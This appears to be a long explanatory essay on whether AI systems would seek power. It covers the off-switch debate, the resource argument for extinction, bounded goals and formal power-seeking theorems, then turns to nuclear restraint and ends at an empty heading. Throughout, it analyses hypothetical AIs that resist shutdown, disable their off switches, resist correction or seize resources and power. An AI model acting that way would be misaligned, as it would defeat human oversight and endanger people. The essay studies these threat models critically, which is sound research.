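Zador also argued that a robot that kills people risks retaliation, and that humans might build "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robots. He concluded that killing everyone would hardly ever be the best plan.

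The threat of retaliation can deter the robot however much it values its task. If r is larger than q, the left side of the inequality is negative, and the robot has no reason to resist at any V. With q = 0.01, a 2 per cent chance of defeat is enough to deter it even when V = 1,000. But if people have decided to switch it off, so that q = 0.9, the chance of defeat has to be about 90 per cent. This deterrence is weakest when the robot has least to lose by fighting, and a superintelligence would presumably be hard to defeat.

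Zador argued that a robot too strong to fear anybody would have countless ways to survive without killing people, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch, so killing would be an odd choice. He may be right, but Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a machine nobody can switch off. A penalty that applied only to hurting people would not prevent this, since the robot could use the force field to protect itself without hurting anyone and then carry on with a bad objective.

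LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker motives than hardwired ones, and asked what else could explain why orangutans don't dominate each other. But for Russell's robot, staying on is worth exactly what it would otherwise expect to lose, qV, which can range from very little to a great deal depending on how much the task matters. Orangutans may have little to gain from dominating each other.

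Russell's main answer to the charge of stupidity was that companies already build machines with the wrong objectives "all the time". Social media companies, for example, had built systems to maximise clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, replied that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and time spent in the app about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, since the company had dropped those objectives because they were wrong. He said its platform was "not super-smart but it is super-powerful", and that competent people had still given it a bad objective.

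LeCun found the story unremarkable, since Facebook had noticed the side effects and corrected them. He agreed with Russell that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective and that people must therefore be able to change it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective was bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Russell's argument provides a possible explanation of the "somehow", which is that the system itself would have a reason to prevent the change. Facebook's recommendation software could not prevent people from changing its objective, so the company's success in correcting it is weak evidence that people could correct a superintelligence.

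LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system was autonomous then. Engineers trained a system in advance, and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. The objection was a good reason not to worry about the systems of 2019, but it is much weaker now that AI agents form plans and revise them when something goes wrong.

Summing up, Bengio thought the question was whether people could handle misalignment. He found it reasonable to think they could, but not certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was not. With some eight billion people alive, a 0.1 per cent chance that everyone dies means eight million expected deaths, so Russell's caution would make sense even if LeCun's optimism were almost entirely right.

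LeCun then proposed using equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives of other AI systems. He had in mind an existing method in which one neural network produces outputs such as images and another learns to judge them. Bengio replied that learned judges tend to be biased. If the judge stops learning, the other network eventually produces only one kind of output, which the judge rates highly. More generally, he worried that as agents become more capable, they can exploit mistakes in their objectives more easily and the mistakes do more harm, which leaves people little time to react.

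Russell proposes changing the robot's goal so that it tries to achieve whatever humans value, while being uncertain what that is. Suppose it thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that its errand is worth 1 to people and a 1 per cent chance that it is worth −10, perhaps because it is about to scald a child it hasn't seen, and that a person will switch it off only in the bad case. Its expected utility is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 if it disables the switch, so it does better by leaving the switch alone. The result depends on the robot believing that people will judge better than it can, which becomes harder to arrange as it becomes more capable than they are.

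### The resource argument

A coffee robot threatens only people who might get in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including people who never tried to stop it, because it would have other uses for what they need to live. Soares told Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

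Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that almost any large project needs energy and matter. Living things contain both, and they depend on sunlight that an AI could collect for itself. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze, whether or not the AI had any use for human bodies. MIRI adds that waste heat from fast-growing industry could make the planet too hot for life within a few months.

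People often reply that the universe is large, and that an AI could leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in the book and its online supplement, that it could do both. In the supplement's *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they point out that humans already had plenty of land when they moved into the forests where chimpanzees live, but wanted that land too. According to Soares, an indifferent AI's choice depends on whether it can get more energy out of the biosphere than it uses getting it.

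The biosphere itself would be of little use to an AI. Soares recalls an old calculation, which he hadn't rechecked, that burning a square metre of it would yield a one-time supply of energy equal to about ten days of sunlight on the same area. The sun and the Earth's surface would be far more useful, so the danger would come mainly from what the AI did with the sun and the surface.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligent AI would have a reason to stop humans from building a rival, even if humans alone were no threat to it. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and the new one might be able to take resources from the first. The first AI might prevent this by watching humans closely, but Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring people who were trying to evade it. Others dispute this, since a very powerful AI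 might be able to spare humanity while giving up almost nothing. An AI able to wipe out humanity quickly would presumably also be good at detecting the construction of a data centre.

Soares states some of the resource argument's assumptions, namely that the AI is indifferent to people and that its goals "can be better achieved with more resources". The argument also assumes that the AI can take the resources without losing something it values more, which might be false if it had rivals of similar strength or a real chance of defeat. Finally, it assumes that the AI cares about results on a large scale, since an agent that only wants to win one chess game has little use for vast resources.

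### Bounded and unbounded goals

A goal is unbounded if an agent can always do better by achieving more of it. Making as many paperclips as possible is an unbounded goal, while making exactly 32 is bounded because the agent gains nothing more once it has made them.

How much an agent would risk depends partly on whether its goal has a limit. Suppose an AI wants only 32 paperclips, and has a 99 per cent chance of getting them if it cooperates with people and a 90 per cent chance if it tries to seize power. If success is worth 1, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.99 and seizing power has an expected utility of 0.9, so the AI cooperates. Now suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible. People will let it make a million, but it could make a trillion if it controlled the whole world. With the same chances of success, cooperating gives it an expected 990,000 paperclips and seizing power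 gives it 900 billion. It would try to seize power even if its chance of success were one in 100,000, since that still gives it an expected ten million.

A bounded goal also makes safeguards more reliable. If nothing the coffee robot does can be worth more than 1 to it, the gain from resisting can't exceed 1, and a penalty of 2 will always be enough. If the value of a task has no upper limit, for any fixed penalty there may be a task valuable enough to outweigh it.

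*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* turns this into practical advice for developers. If an AI mainly wants high scores from whoever grades its work, developers can give it high scores as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. The essay compares this to making sure hungry people can eat without lying or stealing. An AI that already gets what it wants would attempt a takeover only if it thought that was more likely to succeed than continuing to cooperate.

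The essay acknowledges that this stops working once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity. If the paperclip AI's chance of seizing power rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent, it does slightly better by taking over, even for the sake of 32 paperclips. A small aversion to harming people would still stop it. With a penalty of 0.01 for doing so, a takeover is worth 0.989, just less than the 0.99 it gets by cooperating.

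Bostrom also pointed out that an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could never be completely sure it had made them correctly, so it might go on using resources to check. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent, and the first check leaves it 99 per cent sure, the second 99.9 per cent and the third 99.99 per cent. The second check is then worth 0.009 to it and the third only 0.0009. If each check uses resources worth 0.001 to the agent, it will carry out the second and skip the third. Bostrom's agent keeps checking forever only because he assumes that nothing else it could do is worth more, and that using the resources takes away nothing it cares about.

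Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that grew out of training would probably have a messy set of many preferences. If even one of them could never be satisfied, the set as a whole couldn't be either. People want only so much oxygen, but having enough of it doesn't make them content, because they also want wealth and a better world. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could use extra resources to become more certain that it was red, and to build defences against anyone who might paint it blue.

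This supports the claim that an AI would always have some use for more resources, but it doesn't show how much the AI would do to get them. A third check on the paperclips has some value, but less than 0.001, which is too little to justify a war. The tiny benefits of extra certainty would lead to human extinction only if the drawbacks for the AI were even smaller. That might be true for a superintelligence that faced no opposition and gave no weight to human lives. If it gave them even a little weight, the red car would not be a sufficient reason to kill anyone, although a strong unbounded goal might be.

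One could also try to limit how hard an AI works. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who hates doing more work than necessary. He seems harmless until he gets the chance to create a tireless servant to do all his work for him. A lazy superintelligence might do the same, or might remove its own laziness if that took little effort. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the same book, makes the point more technically, saying that AIs that settle for a good enough result "aren't a stable equilibrium".

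They present the lazy man as a simplification of a deeper reason that is harder to convey. Planning that pushes towards a goal without limit, they argue, is simpler and more stable than planning that stops at the right point. This is a prediction about what training would produce, and the analogy supports it only modestly. The lazy man creates his servant because he doesn't care what it will do to anyone else. If he were lazy but fond of his neighbours, he would have a reason to find out how the servant planned to do the work before he let it start.

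## What the theorems on power-seeking prove

The case for instrumental convergence has so far rested on examples. A chess robot and a malaria machine both have a use for more computers, so perhaps almost any agent does. Several researchers have tried to prove the claim instead, which required them to define "power" and decide how to count goals. Their results depend heavily on both decisions.

### Two doors

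Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first lets it choose between outcomes A and B, and the second leads only to outcome C. We don't know what the agent wants, so we treat each outcome as equally likely to be its favourite. It takes the second door only if C is its favourite, which has a probability of 1/3, so it takes the first with probability 2/3. The first door is more likely to lead to what the agent wants, even if the agent doesn't value having a choice for its own sake.

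Now suppose C is a locked room in which the agent could do ten different harmless things, such as humming or counting sheep. If we list each of these separately, there are twelve outcomes, ten of them behind the second door. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent takes the second door with probability 10/12, even though only the list of outcomes has changed.

Both calculations are correct. Anyone who prefers the first has to explain why ten ways of passing the time in a locked room should count as one outcome. The natural explanation is that hardly any agent would care whether it hummed or counted sheep. That is probably true, but it is an assumption about what agents want, and the exercise was meant to avoid such assumptions.

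### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They asked whether fear of power-seeking machines was mere anthropomorphism, as LeCun and Zador had argued, or had a basis in the structure of the choices an agent faces.

The theorems concern an agent that moves between a finite number of states, such as positions in a maze. A reward function assigns each state a number, and the agent collects that number as a reward for every time step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the highest possible total.

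Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they take a reward function R, work out the highest total V the agent could earn starting from s, and average over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

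Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. If its reward is x, the agent collects x at every step for ever, for a total of x/(1 − γ). Subtracting the initial x and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves exactly x. If rewards are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, x is 1/2 on average, so the power of shutdown is 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for ever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the agent picks the higher reward, and the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average. With three states to choose from, the power is 3/4, and with ten it is 10/11. Shutdown has low power because it leaves the agent only one option, even though that option has the highest reward under some reward functions.

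Turner and colleagues also had to define "most reward functions", since there are infinitely many. They take any reward function and consider all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, and the states are A, B and C from the two-door example. C gets the 3 in two of the six arrangements, and A or B gets it in the other four, so four arrangements favour the first door. The same is true of any three different numbers.

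They prove a general version of this. Suppose the agent's options after one action include a copy of all its options after another, with different states in the corresponding places, and that it can't reach those states in any other way. Then for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer. So "most" means at least half of the cases in which the two actions differ, not necessarily nearly all. They compare this to a vote among the rearrangements, and acknowledge in a footnote that a designer may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others.

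The theorems also show that, for an agent that cares about its average reward in the long run, most reward functions make it best not to stay permanently in any one particular state, provided there are enough others where it could stay. A robot in a room, for example, will tend not to stay in the exact centre forever. It may pass through the centre on its way somewhere else, but it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether to end up elsewhere. In Pac-Man, if a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while thousands of other end states remain open in other directions. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, although hardly any of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

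This result answers the charge of anthropomorphism, because the proof doesn't assume that the agent has human motives. But seeking power in this sense is often harmless. The theorem also suggests that a robot will tend not to smash a vase straight away, since smashing it would leave the robot with fewer options. Someone who saves money or learns a second language is seeking power in the same sense.

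The theorem also does not imply that agents always go where they have the most power. Turner and colleagues constructed a small environment in which one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. Only a third of random agents do best on the path to greater power.

Turner and colleagues warn that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that a superintelligence would seek power. They point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the reward functions used in practice are not arbitrary. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents who care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others.

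### From perfect agents to trained ones

The theorem applies to agents that act perfectly and can observe everything about their situation, which no real system does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops both conditions. It covers agents that range from optimal to random, including some that learn by interacting with their environment. Its result depends on being able to redirect the agent by changing some setting, such as its reward function. If rearranging the rewards sends the agent to correspondingly different places, the same kind of counting argument works, because more of the settings will send it towards the larger group of places.

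In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training. A system that scores well in training could have any of several goals, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks. A robot that always fetched coffee might have the goal of getting people coffee, or just of holding a cup. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramár's result is that an agent with a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to the real question than a theorem about every conceivable reward function, but it still requires an assumption about which compatible goals training tends to produce.

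These theorems are also difficult to apply to systems that learn by reinforcement. *The Veto Variable* notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained systems do not generally aim at reward. Reward shapes a system's behaviour during training, but the system may end up aiming at something else, just as a dog trained with biscuits may end up wanting to please its owner. So a theorem about what would maximise a reward function may not describe what a system trained on that function will try to do.

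### Gallow's random agent

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis. He grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would have goals drawn at random, and asks what it would then be likely to do. He sets a low bar for convergence, counting an action as convergent if Sia would choose it from a menu of n actions with a probability above 1/n.

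Sia's goals assign a value to each possible history of the world, including Sia's own actions. If Sia wants to calculate the digits of π, it may prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to conquer anyone. Gallow assumes that every history has the same expected value for Sia, that values above the average are as likely as values equally far below it, and that knowing how much Sia values one history doesn't help predict how much it values another.

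If Sia makes a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An action that is certain to produce one history has the value Sia places on that history, which may be extremely high or low. An action that could lead to many histories has the weighted average of their values, which will usually be middling. Predictable actions are therefore both more likely to rank first and more likely to rank last. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the probabilities that Sia chooses each of three actions are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

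He finds two more biases when Sia makes several choices in a row. One is towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. It takes the first prize only if it likes that prize better than the other nine, so if its goals are random, it turns down the first prize with probability 9/10.

Sia's other bias is towards keeping its present goals, as Bostrom predicted. Suppose Sia can keep its goals and then choose A or B, or it can adopt new goals that will make it choose A. Three histories are possible: A with the old goals, B with the old goals, and A with the new ones. If the values Sia assigns to these histories come from the same distribution, the one with the new goals is best a third of the time, so Sia keeps its goals with probability 2/3.

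Gallow finds no general bias towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, which are survival, self-improvement, better technology and resources. The results of new technology are often hard to predict, which counts slightly against pursuing it. An option that allows more choices later can also be more dangerous. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so a Sia that picks a whole plan in advance is biased towards playing roulette.

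Even where there is a bias, it may be tiny in absolute terms. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. Similarly, Gallow argues, Sia might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be unlikely to do it. He also isn't sure that the biases he identifies make extermination more likely, because a war with humanity could be very unpredictable and a world without other agents might leave Sia with fewer choices.

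### The objection that Gallow left out the useful actions

The strongest published objection to this is that Gallow's result about pairs of actions compares only complete courses of action. No complete course is more likely than any other to suit random goals, but good courses may still tend to begin in similar ways. Many may begin with acquiring technology and resources, which are useful because of what an agent can do with them later.

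Suppose a robot has two days to turn a dial from 0 to a particular number between −10 and 10, and each of the 21 numbers is equally likely to be its goal. By hand it can turn the dial one step a day, so it can reach only the five numbers from −2 to 2. But it could spend the first day building a motor that can turn the dial to any number on the second. The complete plans "build the motor, then turn to 7" and "turn up one step, then another" each have a 1 in 21 chance of hitting the right number, as Gallow's result implies. But the robot has to build the motor for 16 of the 21 goals, and for the other five it can succeed with or without it. Building the motor is therefore a convergent instrumental goal, even though no complete plan that includes it is more likely to be right than any other plan.

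Gallow's work partly covers this case. The motor gives the robot more choices on the second day, and he found a bias towards actions that do so. He denies that technology always has this effect. If the motor might break, or the robot disliked building motors, the answer could change. The bias towards more choices would then favour the motor, but the bias towards predictability would count against it, and his results don't show which would be stronger in general. Still, the example suggests that his negative conclusion about technology and resources is too broad for situations where they reliably widen what an agent can achieve.

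His assumption that values are independent also fits poorly with ordinary goals. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will nearly always like a world with a million and one. For goals like that, more metal is useful almost by definition. But this again assumes something about the content of the goals, though the assumption is very plausible.

### Tarsney's measures of power

Tarsney thinks Gallow and Thorstad have shown that nobody had yet stated the thesis properly, and he tries to do so. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. At any point it can bring about certain "lotteries", which are probability distributions over the outcomes. Roughly, the more lotteries an agent can bring about, the more power it has. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he doesn't need rewards at every step. He also makes few assumptions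 about how the agent's goals are drawn. The draw must favour no outcome over another, rule out no set of goals in advance, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. An instrumental goal is weakly convergent if an agent with randomly drawn goals is at least as likely to choose the option that serves the instrumental goal better as the one that serves it worse. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the better option, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to. Each definition requires this to hold for every way of drawing the agent's goals that meets Tarsney's conditions.

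Tarsney's simplest definition of power is inclusion. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose one door leads to a choice of A or B, and the other leads only to A. An agent that prefers B takes the first door, and an agent that prefers A tosses a coin, since both doors lead to A. If the two preferences are equally likely, the agent takes the first door three times out of four. Tarsney proves that power defined by inclusion is always strictly convergent, as in this example, but not absolutely convergent, because some agents have no use for the extra option.

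His more demanding definition, which he calls interiority, requires the more powerful position to extend what the agent can do in every direction, so that it can do a little better whatever it wants. Suppose one path leads to outcomes A, B and C with a probability of 1/3 each. The other path lets the agent choose one outcome to have a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other two with 1/4 each. An agent that wants only A improves its chances from 1/3 to 1/2. An agent that would be equally happy with A or B improves its chances from 2/3 to 3/4. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes prefers the second path, so power in this sense is absolutely convergent.

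Gallow had objected that if power just means an ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, its usefulness is trivial. Birthday candles that could be had without giving anything up would be useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes that superintelligent robots will carry them. Tarsney replies that his propositions also show that agents will take risks to gain power. Suppose that trying to reach the better of the two paths has a probability p of leaving the agent with an outcome it values at zero. The agent that wants only A will try if (1 − p) × 1/2 is more than 1/3, so it accepts any risk below 1 in 3. The agent that is happy with A or B will try if (1 − p) × 3/4 is more than 2/3, so it accepts only a risk below 1 in 9.

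Tarsney also thinks that inclusion and interiority cover much of Bostrom's list. A living agent can usually choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do, so survival keeps that option and usually adds others. Free information never removes an option either, because an agent can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Tarsney is less confident that the two concepts cover money, energy and computing power, which count only if they help with every goal the agent might have.

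In real choices, each option usually offers something the other lacks. Someone who goes into politics, for example, gives up a quiet private life. Tarsney accepts that his first two definitions of power will seldom or never rank the options a real agent faces, so he adds looser definitions that ignore which particular outcomes the agent can bring about. Some of those are convergent too. But he proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will choose.

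The proof uses a choice between two abilities, veto and promotion, in a case with ten possible outcomes. With the veto, the agent rules out one outcome, and the other nine get a probability of 1/9 each. With promotion, it raises one outcome to a probability of 1/4, and the other nine get 1/12 each. An easily pleased agent, which dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the other nine, is certain of success with the veto but has only an 11/12 chance with promotion. A fussy agent, which wants only one outcome, has a 1/9 chance with the veto and a 1/4 chance with promotion. Nearly all random agents will therefore choose the veto if nearly all are easily pleased, and promotion if nearly all are fussy. Tarsney's conditions on how the goals are drawn allow both cases, so nobody can say in advance which ability gives more power in a sense that predicts behaviour.

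By contrast, absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, would give every agent in Tarsney's framework the best outcome it can imagine, so no other option could be better. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence would help predict the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. He allows for exceptions if the AI already expects to do very well without more power, or if seizing power would require great sacrifices. In a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for anything like total control, convergence might be of relatively little help in predicting behaviour.

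This is the most useful positive result because it connects the abstract thesis to the case people fear. It also makes the prediction depend on how far ahead of everyone else a particular AI would be, which no theorem about goals can establish.

### Thorstad's three steps

Thorstad argues that even a perfect proof that power is useful would leave most of the argument for catastrophe still to be made. He separates three claims that writers often treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents achieve their final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

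An agent may not pursue something useful if getting it would mean giving up something it values more. Gallow says a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Even an agent that does pursue something useful may not cause a catastrophe, because it may care about other things as well. Thorstad is happy to draw a salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

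Thorstad says that an AI's goals would have to be wrong in a rather extreme way for it to seek power to the point of disempowering people. It might give far too little weight to the harm of doing so, or it might want something else so much that the harm hardly counted in comparison. The coffee robot's penalty could fail in the same two ways. Some misalignment is easy to believe in, but the claim that training would produce misalignment this extreme needs a separate argument.

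Thorstad then makes three objections to using Turner's theorem to support the catastrophic claim, one of which he calls premise shifting. The theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but people draw a conclusion from it about disempowering humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales also has a reason to stay on, and it can put itself in a better position to achieve its goals without harming anyone. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try.

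He is right about the gap. An AI that resists shutdown can also resist correction, which might make a temporary harm permanent. But this still requires the AI to have harmful goals, which the theorem doesn't show.

His objection about "threat durability" uses an imagined place called Dreamland, a larger version of the locked room with ten amusements. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of states. The agent can move freely between them but can never leave the network, and all it can do there is harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. By Turner's own theorem, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland.

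Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem must choose between two unwelcome answers. They can agree that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy technical fix. Or they can answer that an intelligent agent would see all the states in Dreamland as roughly the same and wouldn't be tempted by their number. He sympathises with the second answer, but it means that counting states is a bad way to predict behaviour. In that case, we can't conclude that agents would avoid shutdown just because it is only one state.

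A defender could accept this and still expect trouble, because the goals people worry about usually concern the outside world. An agent that wants paperclips won't get any in Dreamland, so it would avoid Dreamland as well as shutdown. That seems correct, but the agent would avoid both because of what it wants, not because of how many states each contains, which is the informal argument about the coffee robot again.

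Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can learn little about how an agent will act from how it would act if its goals were rearranged. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he was lucky not to be one. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, more of the rearrangements would favour crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Similarly, Thorstad argues, an AI trained in a reasonably sensible way needn't be lucky to have goals that allow people to switch it off. In an earlier version of his critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he called this "designer neutrality", arguing that a model that assumes nothing about designers can show at most that they need to use some judgement.

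This is his best objection, because it applies to every theorem that starts from random goals. Its strength depends on how precisely training fixes an AI's goals. If training fixes an AI's attitude to humans as firmly as Thorstad's upbringing fixed his attitude to old ladies, it doesn't matter how many other goals the AI could have had. If training leaves many goals open, as Krakovna and Kramár suppose, then the proportion of them that would give the AI a reason to resist shutdown does matter.

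### An older model about resources

An earlier theorem comes closer to showing that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. In 2015, as Thorstad describes, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe divided into regions. At each step, a superintelligence divides its resources among the regions and acts in each, and the resources it spends may yield new ones for the next step. Its total utility is the sum of what it gets from every region. If it doesn't care what happens in one region, it won't mind stripping that region of resources, and it will strictly prefer to if it can use them to get more utility elsewhere.

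If humans live in the region the AI doesn't care about, this is a disaster for them. Soares later made roughly the same argument about the sun and the Earth's surface. But the model assumes indifference from the start, so Thorstad doubts that instrumental convergence explains the result. The result depends on how the AI weighs what happens to people against its other aims, a familiar kind of moral trade-off. Tarsney adds that the model assumes a great deal about the environment, including fixed rules for how resources grow, so it gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

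### How the defenders can reply

Tarsney offers one answer to the point about the bank. An AI might well be averse to seeking power, as Thorstad is averse to robbery, and then no theorem could guarantee that it would seek power. But someone who knows nothing about the AI's goals has no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it. The two possibilities roughly cancel out, so agents may still tend, on balance, to choose options that give them more power.

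This reply works only if people are that ignorant. Thorstad would say they aren't, because developers deliberately try to give AI systems scruples. So the disagreement is less about the theorems than about whether those efforts succeed, which Tarsney leaves open.

Tarsney also points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". He thinks it would be more useful to know how likely an agent is to seek power when it would probably fail and failure would be very bad for it, but nobody has a well-founded way of calculating this yet.

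An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and they are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, because then one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it.

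### What both sides can accept

Gallow, Thorstad, Turner and Tarsney can all agree that an agent with most kinds of goals would have some reason to keep its options open, and that the disadvantages of acting on this reason, or other things the agent valued, could outweigh it. Gallow and Thorstad don't deny that power would be useful to many agents, and Turner and Tarsney don't claim to have proved that a superintelligence would disempower humanity.

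For the coffee robot, the theorems support the assumption that V is usually positive, meaning that the robot would lose something by being switched off. They don't determine r, the chance that people would defeat it, or h, the weight it gives to harming them. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power covers the case where both are close to zero. An AI that could take over the world at almost no risk, and gave almost no weight to harming people, would probably take over for nearly any goal it could pursue better that way. Thorstad can accept this too, since his bank robber would need to be just as unscrupulous.

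## The argument from human restraint with nuclear weapons

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb. It was perhaps closer than any earlier state to the position Tarsney describes, in which an agent could gain nearly absolute power at little risk, yet it didn't try to conquer the world. Elon Musk finds this remarkable. *The Most Powerful Thing America Ever Did Wasn’t Building the Bomb* (Huffman, 2026) reposts a passage that quotes him as saying America "could have basically taken over the world" and instead helped to rebuild Europe and Japan. The rest of the passage is about which country should hold the power that AI will bring, so it concerns the people who control an AI, not the AI itself.

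Bostrom discusses the American nuclear monopoly in connection with AI, but according to Dialogue Review, he thinks much of what restrained the Americans would not restrain a machine. The more hopeful argument, that an AI would show restraint because humans did, is common in conversation but has no standard published version, so the one below is a reconstruction.

1. Since 1945, states with conflicting interests have had weapons that could devastate their opponents.
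2. They have held back from using them, even in wars against opponents who could not reply in kind.
3. They held back mainly for reasons that any highly intelligent and powerful agent would share.
4. A superintelligence would be such an agent.
5. Therefore a superintelligence able to destroy humanity would probably hold back too.

The argument depends on states having also held back against opponents who could not retaliate. Two states that can destroy each other hold back for the same reason the coffee robot does when r, its chance of defeat, is high. If that were the only reason for restraint, it would tell us little about a superintelligence that humans couldn't hurt. The restraint must also have had reasons behind it, because if the world simply got lucky, there are no reasons for an AI to share. Whether an AI would share them depends on what they were.

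### Hiroshima and the American monopoly

The United States, the first government to get the atomic bomb, dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki on 9 August, within a month of its first test. Estimates of the number killed by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Japan could not retaliate with a nuclear weapon because neither it nor any ally had one. The usual count of years without nuclear war starts the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, so it leaves out both attacks.

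A defender of the restraint argument can answer that few people yet regarded the bomb as special. In March 1945, ordinary incendiary bombs killed some 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night, and an atomic bomb could look like a more efficient way to do the same thing. This is a fair answer, but it implies that governments had to learn restraint, partly from what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

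Some prominent people wanted America to exploit its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, proposed using the threat of war to force the Soviet Union into a world government. He sometimes denied this afterwards, but the public record shows that he did espouse "a form of preventive war" (Perkins, *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*). The mathematician John von Neumann was another advocate, according to Dialogue Review. The American government tried a milder approach with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic weapons under an international agency and removed the great powers' veto over penalties for cheating. Stalin could see that America and its allies would outvote him, and the plan collapsed.

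In an early Cold War assessment quoted by Schwartz (2024), officials thought that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that many would doubt it was just. They expected such doubts to be more common abroad, particularly in Western Europe.

It is unclear how much the United States gave up by not attacking the Soviet Union. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and could deliver them only by aeroplane. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and then making more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He guessed that Stalin, who cared little about casualties, would have responded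 by overrunning the rest of Europe.

American officials also thought they had more time than they did. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, a 1949 intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviets tested one a few months after the report. Bostrom nevertheless thinks America could have made itself the world's sole ruling power, and that a nuclear war of conquest would have done too much moral, economic, political and human damage, according to Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020). If the sceptical reader is right about Soviet resilience, America had less to gain than Bostrom supposes, and needed less restraint to pass it up.

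### Wars against opponents without the bomb

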